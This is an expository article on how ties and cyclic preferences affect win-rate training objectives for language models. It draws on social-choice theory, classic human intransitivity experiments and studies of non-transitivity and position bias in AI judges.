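# Ties and cyclic preferences in win-rate objectives for AI alignment

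## Win rates, ties and cycles: the ideas needed

After a language model has learned to produce fluent text, developers use preference learning to adjust it so that people like its answers better. The training data are comparisons, in which a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Developers collect comparisons because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. A win-rate objective uses this data directly, by training the model so that its answers beat those of some other model as often as possible.

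Ties and cycles in preference data complicate win-rate objectives. Judges may find two answers equally good, and such ties can leave several quite different models with the same top score. A group of judges may also prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. In such a cycle, no answer beats all the others.

### From comparisons to win rates

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes a record of preference data as a prompt, two candidate responses and a label marking the preferred one. Developers choose the prompts and the source of each response, and both responses often come from the same model. Only the label depends on the judges, who may be people or other language models. Some developers ask annotators to rank a longer list of responses and then break each ranking into pairs.

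The preference probability, written P(y ≻ y′), is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y′ for a given prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, treats each label as one sample from this population quantity. Nobody observes the quantity directly, since a dataset covers only a sparse set of the possible pairs, so developers either train a second model to predict the labels or instruct an existing language model to act as judge. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) identifies these as the two common methods.

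A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, some more likely than others. A policy is the model seen in this light, as a probability distribution over responses, and π(y) is the probability that policy π gives response y. The win rate of π against an opponent μ averages the preference probability over everything the two might produce:

win rate of π against μ = the sum, over all pairs y and y′, of π(y) · μ(y′) · P(y ≻ y′)

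In other words, the win rate is the share of contests that π wins when, in each contest, a random judge compares one response drawn from each policy. For many prompts, the win rate is the average across prompts. The opponent, which Zhang and Ranganath call the anchor, may be an older version of the model, a rival, or a second policy also in training. Because the formula is a weighted average, the win rate of a mixture of two policies is the average of their win rates, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

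Zhang and Ranganath also give a reason to make win rate the central measure. They impose two conditions on any score for a model. When the model and its opponent each have one fixed response to one prompt, the score must rise with the preference probability. In all other cases, the score must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, allowing for a strictly increasing transformation of the preference probability inside the average. The argument depends on accepting these conditions, and a developer who cares about how strongly people feel, as well as which response they choose, has some reason to reject them. Zhang and Ranganath's preference label also takes only two values, so ties can't be recorded until someone decides how to encode them.

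Most objectives add a restraint. The reference policy is the model as it stood before preference training, and developers usually want the trained policy to stay near it. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence of π from the reference = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) · log(π(y) / reference probability of y)

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π shifts probability onto responses that the reference rarely gives. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model has largely kept the capabilities of the reference. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the quantity that training maximises.

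### Three things called a tie

Researchers use the word "tie" for equal rewards, for a preference probability of exactly one half, and for a recorded label of "no preference". These often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

A reward is a single number for the quality of a response. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the preference probability depends only on the difference between two rewards r:

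P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. Bradley–Terry has no separate outcome for "these are equally good", so a judge who follows the model picks one of two equal responses at random, and the resulting label looks like any other.

A preference probability of one half can also arise when nobody is indifferent. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, while the other is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Half the judges prefer each, so the preference probability is one half. It would also be one half if both responses were worth 2 to everybody and the judges picked at random. Anyone who wants to avoid pleasing one group at the expense of another would favour the first response in the divided population but have no reason to prefer either in the indifferent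 one. One comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that two are enough under mild structural conditions.

With finite data, it is also hard to tell a win rate of exactly one half from one close to it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of two models with an observed win rate of 0.56 after 50 judgments. If that is the true rate, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 731 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A comparison without a clear winner is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

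Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assume for parts of their analysis that no two distinct responses have a preference probability of exactly one half. They argue that an odd number of labellers cannot split evenly and that a more precise comparison can settle any remaining tie. This is reasonable for answers that differ in substance, but less convincing for paraphrases of the same answer, which language models often generate. An odd number of labellers forced to choose between two paraphrases will always produce a winner, but which one wins may depend on who happened to be on the panel.

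The recorded label depends on which options annotators are given. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) find in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers commonly let labellers decline a hard choice, then treat the answer as "equally preferable", with probability one half for each response. Some researchers add an "incomparable" option and omit those pairs from the dataset. At least one team offers no way to declare a tie because it considers such cases too rare to matter. In *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents in head-to-head contests, a judge can mark both results as unacceptable. This verdict has its own label but counts as a tie in the rating, since it expresses no preference. A recorded tie may therefore mean that both responses were good, that both were bad, or that the judge could not decide.

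### How to count a tie

The tie example, which recurs in later sections, has one prompt and three responses. A and B are equally good, and every judge prefers both to C. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.2. No finite rewards produce this example exactly under Bradley–Terry, because a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, though a gap of 5 already gives 0.993. The example fits the simpler judge described by Beirami and colleagues. That judge always picks the response with the higher reward and gives each response half a point when the rewards are equal.

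Suppose a policy that always answers A is compared with the reference. One time in five, the reference answers C and loses. The other four times, it answers A or B, and the result is a tie. The policy's win rate depends on how much a tie is worth.

| Contest | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (or always B) against the reference | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Always C against the reference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
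| The reference against always A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the two sides, always A and the reference | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Of these three rules, only half credit makes the two sides' win rates add to one. It also gives any policy a score of 0.5 against itself, which makes 0.5 a natural threshold between better and worse. The reference policy in the tie example scores 0.16 against itself with no credit and 0.84 with full credit, and neither number is informative without the tie rate.

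Evaluators count ties differently in practice. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores, counts a tie after rounding to three decimals as a win for neither. *CoArena* uses half credit and describes it as the standard approximation. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual creativity in text-only models, reports both a raw win rate and the half-credit version, (W + 0.5T) / (W + L + T), where W, L and T are the numbers of wins, losses and ties. Full credit appears mostly in derivations. Beirami and colleagues use the probability that a random reference response has a reward no higher than y's, which is the full-credit score of y, and the probability that its reward is strictly lower, which is the no-credit score. The average of the two is the half-credit score, which they call the calibrated reward.

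When answers have more than two levels of quality, the choice of tie rule can reverse a comparison between policies, even though all three rules rank A and B equally and C below them in the tie example. Suppose the reference gives a poor answer 10% of the time, a middling one 80% and an excellent one 10%. A steady policy always gives the middling answer, while a mixed policy gives a poor or an excellent answer with equal probability. With no credit for ties, the mixed policy is ahead, 0.45 to 0.10. With full credit, the steady policy is ahead, 0.90 to 0.55. With half credit, both score 0.50. The rule also changes the gap between answering A and answering C in the tie example, which can be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so the same KL penalty has more influence under some rules than others.

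Another option is to drop ties. Lee treats this as a best case, since only decisive judgments show which side is preferred. The two sides' shares then add to one again, but they no longer average over everything the policies produce. In the tie example, a policy that always answers A would score 1.0 against the reference by winning one contest in five and tying the rest. Lee finds that other ways of encoding ties give smaller measured differences between models and require more judgments. Half credit gives a smaller difference because it divides the same surplus of wins over losses by a larger total, which includes the ties.

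Unless the text says otherwise, a tie counts one half from here on, and P(y ≻ y′) includes that half.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

Preferences are transitive if, whenever a majority prefers y to y′ and a majority prefers y′ to y″, a majority also prefers y to y″. Any preferences that follow from a reward are transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than transitivity. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model fixes the probability that they prefer A to C at about 0.778.

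Each person in a group can be perfectly consistent while the group is not. Consider three annotators with these rankings, best response first:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C
- Annotator 2: B, C, A
- Annotator 3: C, A, B

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a Condorcet cycle, a series of responses in which a majority prefers each to the next and the last to the first. The cycle is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described the paradox. Pásztor and colleagues let the share of the population holding each of the three rankings vary, and the cycle persists as long as every share is below one half.

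The cycle example, also used in later sections, has a stronger loop. Its preference probabilities are P(A ≻ B) = 0.7, P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.8. Its reference policy gives each response with probability one third. The table shows how often judges prefer the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C | Average against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
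| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.567 |

Consistent rankings alone cannot produce these numbers. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of consistent judges the three probabilities would add to at most 2, but here they add to 2.1. At least a tenth of the judges must therefore have cyclic preferences, perhaps because they attend to a different quality in each pair. One population that fits has 20% of judges with the ranking A, B, C, 30% with B, C, A, 40% with C, A, B, and 10% who hold all three preferences.

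The margin between two responses is P(y ≻ y′) minus P(y′ ≻ y), which is zero for an even split. In the cycle example, the margins around the loop are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Lee's margin is half as large because it is defined as the preference probability minus one half. The Borda score of a response is its average preference probability against responses drawn from some comparison distribution. When that distribution is the opponent's policy, the Borda score equals the win rate of a policy that always gives that response, as in the last column of the table. In the table, 70% of judges prefer A to B, but the two have equal Borda scores because A loses heavily to C.

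A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Liu and colleagues note that there can be at most one. Neither running example has one. In the cycle example, each response loses to another. In the tie example, A and B never lose, but neither has a majority over the other.

Ties also affect how short a cycle can be. Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair of responses splits the judges evenly, any set with a Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three, so an example with three responses can stand for longer cycles. With ties, this can fail. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while judges split evenly between A and C and between B and D. The four responses form a Condorcet cycle, but no three of them do, because any three include a tied pair.

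### Two questions for every objective

For each objective, the following sections cover whether a best policy exists and whether it is unique. Existence depends on what "best" means. If it means having the highest win rate against one fixed opponent, a best policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. In the cycle example, C scores highest against the uniform reference, at 0.567. If "best" means beating every alternative, the same example has no best response, because every response in the cycle loses to another. Even C loses to B, which 60% of judges prefer.

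Uniqueness can refer to the policy or to the score. In the tie example the best score is unique, a win rate of 0.6 against the reference, but infinitely many policies reach it, including always answering A, always answering B and every mixture of the two. Two training runs could therefore reach the same win rate but produce policies that give users different answers. The policies could also differ in their KL divergence from the reference, which is about 1.61 for always answering A and only about 0.51 for always answering B, because the reference already favoured B.

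Some objectives train two policies against each other instead of against a fixed opponent. "Best" then usually means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. With half credit for ties and no KL penalty, each side can score at least one half by copying the other, so both sides score exactly one half at every equilibrium, even if there is more than one.

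## How often people and AI judges tie or choose in cycles

Psychologists have looked for cycles in people's choices since the 1950s, mostly with gambles or hypothetical candidates. Studies of AI judges are much newer and use chatbot answers, which are closer to what win-rate objectives compare. In both kinds of study, it matters whether a cycle comes from one inconsistent judge or from a group of judges who are each consistent.

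### Experiments on individual people

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May published one of the first experiments. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. He showed them two of three candidates at a time and did not accept "indifferent" as an answer. From best to worst, the candidates ranked X, Y, Z in intelligence; Y, Z, X in looks; and Z, X, Y in wealth. Seventeen students (27%) preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. May proposed that they picked whichever candidate was better on two of the three criteria. This is a majority vote among one person's three criteria, like the vote among three annotators in the earlier example.

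In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce such loops reliably. He started from a rule by which an employer might sensibly choose the applicant with the higher IQ if the gap is more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose A has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. The employer treats the 3-point gaps as ties and so prefers A to B and B to C on experience, but prefers C to A on IQ, which completes the loop.

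Tversky built five gambles on the same principle. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 in the first to 11/24 in the last, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chance only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some participants to compare neighbouring gambles by prize and distant ones by chance of winning.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers already leaned towards a cycle. Each of the eight then made every comparison 20 times over five weekly sessions, again with no option to express indifference. One participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of the comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the best odds over the one with the largest prize 85% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices, and five of those six cycles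 were significant at the 5% level in Tversky's test. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

Tversky selected the participants and designed the gambles to bring out the effect, so none of these numbers is a rate for people in general. He wrote that the experiments did not address whether human preferences are generally transitive.

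### Telling a cycle from noise

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Tversky therefore said that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time, and looked for cycles in these preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such a cycle does not show that the person's preferences are intransitive. They describe a dissertation adviser who is offered two places to meet her student and always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings of the places by distance on those days match the three annotators' rankings. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although her choices on any given day follow a single consistent ranking.

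Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test. It rearranges the limit from the previous section, under which the three probabilities around a loop add to at most 2 if every choice comes from some ranking:

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

The adviser passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. A second adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. She fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, even though her majority choices don't form a cycle. The cycle example also fails, since 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 is 1.1.

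May's data cannot distinguish a fixed two-out-of-three rule from shifting attention, because each student answered only once per pair. A student who flipped a coin for each pair would choose May's loop one time in eight, so coin flips would account for about 8 of the 17 students who chose it. If a student instead thought of one criterion at random for each pair and chose by that criterion alone, each step of the loop would have a probability of 2/3. The whole loop would then occur 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time, close to the 27% May observed.

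Indifference leads to more cycles when participants have to choose. Someone who is indifferent among three options and chooses at random will choose in a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. With five options, the chance of at least one cycle is 88%. Asking each question an odd number of times and taking the majority answer does not lower these rates, because the majority is still equally likely to favor either option. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests for majority cycles may have very high false-positive rates in small samples when choice probabilities are close to one half.

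For the same reason, counting loops is a poor way to tell whether a person has cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of five gambles. Each student made every comparison 20 times, which gave 200 chances for a loop per gamble set. A student who flipped coins would produce about 50 loops. Only 2 of the 54 results violated the inequalities significantly. Both came from the same student and had 29 and 46 loops. The other 52 results had between 0 and 55.

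Reanalysis of older data gave similar results. Six of Tversky's eight participants had choice proportions that broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 datasets, including May's, that pooled answers across people. Twelve fell outside the limits. Four of those did so significantly, about as many as a 5% test would produce by chance.

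These results do not rule out modest inconsistency. In simulations, the test detected 76.6% of violations drawn at random from all possible ones, many of them large. A violation the size of the one in the cycle example would be much harder to detect. With 20 repetitions per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, well above the excess of 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting such a violation would require roughly 380 repetitions per pair.

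Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the mixture account's assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for every choice. On the rival account, a person has stable preferences during a block of questions but sometimes makes errors, and experimenters can estimate the error rate by repeating questions. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) lists several failed attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern. However, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of the gambling task and find many individuals with predictable majority loops. A supporter of the mixture account could accept that finding and still deny that anyone's preferences are intransitive at a given moment, as in the adviser example.

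A win-rate objective depends only on preference probabilities, so the reason for a loop matters less than whether the loop would persist with more data. If the adviser were the judge, these probabilities would form a cycle, however sensible her reasons. When an experimenter forces an indifferent person to choose, a loop can appear even though the true probabilities are all one half. The reanalysis of pooled data shows that people with consistent rankings could have produced nearly all of those datasets. It does not rule out cycles in a population's majority preferences, because a group of such people can still form a majority cycle.

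### How alignment papers use this evidence

Papers that propose training methods for cyclic preferences often assert that human preferences are intransitive without measuring whether they are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that transitivity "contradicts evidence in human decision-making" and cite only May and Tversky. Neither study involved judging text, and Tversky lists May's among the earlier experiments that found no significant violation of transitivity in majority choices. Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 studies after 1985 that credited Tversky with showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice. Fewer than ten of those studies acknowledged a 1985 reanalysis in which only one of his violations remained significant.

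Zhang and colleagues also point out that reward models based on Bradley–Terry reach only about 70% accuracy and that models that compare two responses directly do better. This is some evidence against Bradley–Terry, but not specifically for cycles. Noisy labels limit the accuracy of any model, and a more flexible model can fit better for many reasons other than cycles.

Other papers make the claim about populations. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, accept that transitivity may hold for individuals in some contexts but say that it often fails across broader populations, citing another alignment paper. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, attribute the claim to "recent empirical studies" and cite two works from 2024. The claim is more plausible for populations than for individuals, because disagreement between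 people can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive. But disagreement does not always produce a cycle, and the experiments with gambles cannot show how often it does among people who compare chatbot answers.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured cycles in the preferences of two AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares two models' answers. For each pair of answers, they computed a preference between 0 and 1 from the probabilities the judge assigned to its two possible verdicts. They did this twice for each order of the answers and averaged the four results. The measurements therefore describe each judge separately, not a population.

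The researchers then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the models' answers were not transitive. Their main count treats a preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, so it includes violations that are not cycles, such as ties between A and B and between B and C but a preference for A over C. A second count has no tie band, so almost all the violations it finds are strict cycles. The table gives both counts as percentages of instructions.

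| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| One ahead, two close: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Two close, one behind: Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
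| All close: Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, both counts are highest when the three models are close in quality. Xu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is less transitive. That holds for the count with ties, but without the tie band GPT-3.5-Turbo has fewer loops than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four rows. Most of the difference between the judges therefore comes from near-ties.

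The count with ties is also hard to interpret, because a judge who follows Bradley–Terry exactly can still produce violations. If the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52 and B to C with probability 0.52, the model implies a probability of 0.54 for A over C. The researchers' rule treats the first two as ties and the third as a win, so the count includes a violation even though a single reward fits all three probabilities. The strict count is more relevant to whether a best response exists, and it never exceeds 3% in these tests.

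A judge with a low rate of loops can still be a poor judge. One who always chose the longer answer would never produce a loop, because lengths are ordered. Xu and colleagues suggest that something like this explains the low strict count for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they think relied on fixed biases when it could not assess quality.

*ELSPR* (2025), one of the few later works on the problem, proposes a way to clean the data used to train AI judges. It describes GPT-4's non-transitivity as significant, based on earlier studies, including Xu and colleagues'. Both judges in the table date from 2023, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

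### Position bias

Many AI judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues call a preference consistent if the judge favours the same answer in both orders. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one of the three comparisons was inconsistent for over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent. For the three close models, however, swapping the order still reversed its preference in about 40% of comparisons, and all three comparisons were consistent for only 217 of the 805 instructions.

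Nearly all the violations occurred on the other 588 instructions. With the tie band, the judge's preferences were intransitive on 67 of these (11%) and on one of the 217 consistent ones. Without the band, the numbers were 22 and one. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, since some violations remain when order has no effect on any verdict, but only one instruction supports this argument for these three models.

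Their experiments with different prompts support it better. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before judging, consistent instructions rose from 217 to 301, but violations also rose, from 68 to 153 with the tie band and from 23 to 47 without it. Reducing position bias therefore does not necessarily reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when answers are of similar quality, as May's students may have done. Giving the judge a checklist instead of asking it to reason lowered violations with the tie band only from 68 to 64.

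Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order, with the smallest reduction for the three close models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations, because it turned many strong but contradictory preferences into scores near one half. A judge that gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first will score every pair at exactly 0.5 after averaging, which looks like a tie even though the judge never rated the two answers equally good.

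### How tie labels arise and what happens to them

The experiments by May, Tversky, and Regenwetter and colleagues all required participants to choose an option, so the data contain no ties even where participants were indifferent. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that future experiments let participants report indifference, and cite laboratory work showing that it is common.

Letting an AI judge declare ties did not make it more consistent. Xu and colleagues added this option to the prompt that asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason first. The number of consistent instructions fell from 301 to 210, and violations without the tie band rose from 47 to 92. Some of the added violations may not be strict loops, because a judge that can declare ties may produce scores of exactly one half. With the tie band, violations fell slightly, from 153 to 144. Xu and colleagues think the judge may have used the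 option to avoid looking for small differences.

None of these experiments measured the share of tie labels in a public preference dataset or on a platform where users compare chatbots. The AI judges' near-ties are a poor substitute because their frequency depends on how wide a band counts as a near-tie and on how much position bias the averaging cancels out. A tie rate from people would also be hard to interpret without the annotators' instructions, since annotators may be told to choose the slightly better answer or to use "tie" only for answers they cannot tell apart.

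Developers also have to decide what to do with ties before training. Kaufmann and colleagues found that some give each response half the credit, while others omit pairs that annotators call incomparable. The definitions in Zhang and colleagues and in Wu and colleagues instead assume a judge who returns 1 with probability P(y ≻ y′) and 0 otherwise, which amounts to labelling ties at random.

In the tie example, omitting ties removes every comparison between A and B. The remaining data show that both beat C but not that they are equally good. Half credit records that equality exactly, while random labels record it only on average. In 100 randomly labeled comparisons of A with B, A will win between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. With a single comparison, one of the two always looks better. If we compare each pair of three equally good responses once, random labels will produce a cycle a quarter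 of the time, and that cycle won't reflect any judge's preferences.

The treatment of near-ties may matter less for rankings of whole models. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo's preferences and compared the result with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, a platform where users vote on pairs of answers. The rank correlation was 85.4% when they used the judge's exact preferences, 84.8% when they gave half credit for scores in the tie band and 84.4% when they counted anything above one half as a win. With only 20 models, these differences are too small to favour one method.

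### Win rates against a single baseline

AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline, so the ranking can depend on which baseline is used. In the cycle example, each baseline puts a different option first. With A as the baseline, C comes first with a win rate of 0.8. With B as the baseline, A comes first with 0.7, and with C as the baseline, B comes first with 0.6.

Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models on average. The overall win rates contained no strict loop when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, because loops on individual instructions were too rare to produce one in the average. When they used one random order and a single verdict per pair, a loop appeared: Qwen1.5-72B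 beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The rankings can disagree without a loop because win rates do not follow Bradley–Terry exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models tested, had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry would therefore predict a win rate of 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 0.72. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 1.8 percentage points, so this gap could be chance. Sampling error could also explain some of the changes in rank, especially between models of similar quality.

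As an alternative, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry score to the results. After a correction for answer length, their ranking had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena, against 95.0% for AlpacaEval's own ranking. This small gain suggests that a single baseline was already adequate to rank these models roughly. The choice of opponent can have a larger effect in training than in ranking existing models, because training against a fixed opponent changes the model to exploit whatever beats that opponent.

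## Maximising win rate against a fixed opponent

The simplest win-rate objective keeps the opponent fixed throughout training, so finding the best policy is an ordinary maximisation problem. Cyclic preferences do not prevent a solution, but the solution may depend on the opponent, and without a KL penalty many other policies may be equally good.

### The best policies without a penalty

Let s(y) be the score of response y, meaning its Borda score against the opponent. The win rate is an average of these scores:

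win rate of π = the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) · s(y)

A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent is the average of its responses' scores, where a response's score is its own win rate against that opponent. If there are finitely many responses, at least one has the highest score. The average cannot exceed that score, and a policy reaches it exactly when it gives only top-scoring responses. The argument does not require preferences to be transitive. The best policy is unique only if a single response has the top score.

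In the tie example, the policies that never answer C do best against the reference. The same policies are optimal against any other opponent, because A and B have identical preference probabilities against every response, and C's score is always 0.5 lower than theirs.

In the cycle example, always answering C is the only best policy against the uniform reference. Cyclic preferences can also produce many best policies. Against an opponent that answers A or B with equal probability, A and C both score 0.6, so every mixture of them is optimal, even though 80% of judges prefer C to A. The best policy is unique unless two or more responses tie for the highest score, and an even split among judges between two responses is neither necessary nor sufficient for their scores to be equal.

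A best policy may not exist when there are infinitely many possible responses. Suppose that judges always prefer the longer of two answers, and that the opponent gives an answer of length 1 with probability 1/2, length 2 with probability 1/4, length 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. An answer of length n then scores 1 − 1.5/2ⁿ. The scores approach 1 but never reach it, so for every policy there is a better one. A limit on length, which developers impose in practice, makes the set of responses finite and ensures that a best policy exists, though in this example that policy always gives answers of the maximum length.

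### Other ways to score a win

A rise in preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds as much to win rate as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99. Zhang and Ranganath allow other weightings by applying the strictly increasing transformation mentioned earlier, h, to the probability, and call the result the h-win rate. The ordinary win rate is the case where h leaves the probability unchanged. Another choice for h is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a preference is the difference between two rewards, so maximising this version is the same as maximising average reward.

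The choice of h can change which response is best. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses. Response 4 beats each of the others with probability 0.75. The other three form a cycle in which 1 beats 2 with probability 0.99, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.75 and 3 beats 1 with probability 0.75. Against a uniform opponent, response 4 has the highest win rate, 0.69, and response 1 is next with 0.50. Response 4 also has the highest average log-odds, 0.82 against 0.60 for response 1. But if response 1 beat response 2 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, its average log-odds would rise to 1.18, the highest of the four, while its win rate would barely change.

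In the informal version of Zhang and Ranganath's Proposition 4.1, if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, all these objectives share "the same optimal solution", whatever h and the opponent are. This solution maximises win rate against every possible opponent. The formal version equates *sets* of optimal policies, because several responses may share the highest reward.

The proof compares each set with the policies that give only highest-reward responses. Under Bradley–Terry, P(y ≻ y′) rises with the reward of y for every y′. Applying a strictly increasing h preserves the ordering of responses by reward, and so does averaging over the opponent's responses, so a response has the highest score if and only if it has the highest reward.

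The formal version also assumes that rewards are finite and that the model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policies. Finite rewards rule out sure wins, which can add policies to the set of best policies. If A always beats B and both always beat C, then A and B both have a win rate of 1 against an opponent that always answers C, although A is better. The tie example also contains sure wins, but they don't affect the result, since replacing the infinite reward gap with a gap of 5 gives the same set of best policies.

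### How the best reply changes with the opponent

If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy can be different for each opponent, just as a different response ranked first against each baseline in the cycle example. The last column of the table shows the results with a KL penalty of strength 0.25 and a uniform reference.

| Opponent | Best response without a penalty | Its win rate | Best policy with a penalty (A, B, C) |
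|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | C | 0.567 | 0.286, 0.286, 0.427 |
| Always A | C | 0.8 | 0.210, 0.094, 0.696 |
| Always B | A | 0.7 | 0.571, 0.257, 0.172 |
| Always C | B | 0.6 | 0.108, 0.534, 0.358 |

A developer who trains a model against the uniform policy, then trains each new model against the previous one, would get C, then B, then A, then C again. The sequence returns to C even though each new model has a win rate of at least 0.6 against the previous one.

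The response with the highest win rate can also depend on the opponent when preferences are transitive. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner. But against an opponent that gives each response equally often, B scores 0.6 and A only 0.567, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. A comes first if the opponent answers A more than half the time and divides the rest equally between B and C.

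*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of this. For any opponent fixed in advance, there are preferences with a Condorcet winner that does not come first. If the opponent is chosen after the preferences are known, some choice always puts the Condorcet winner first. The paper also shows that for some transitive preferences, the choice of opponent can put the best response in any position except last. The order is the same for every opponent if preferences are strongly transitive, which means that when A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition. The example above does not, because only 60% prefer A to C while 90% prefer B to C.

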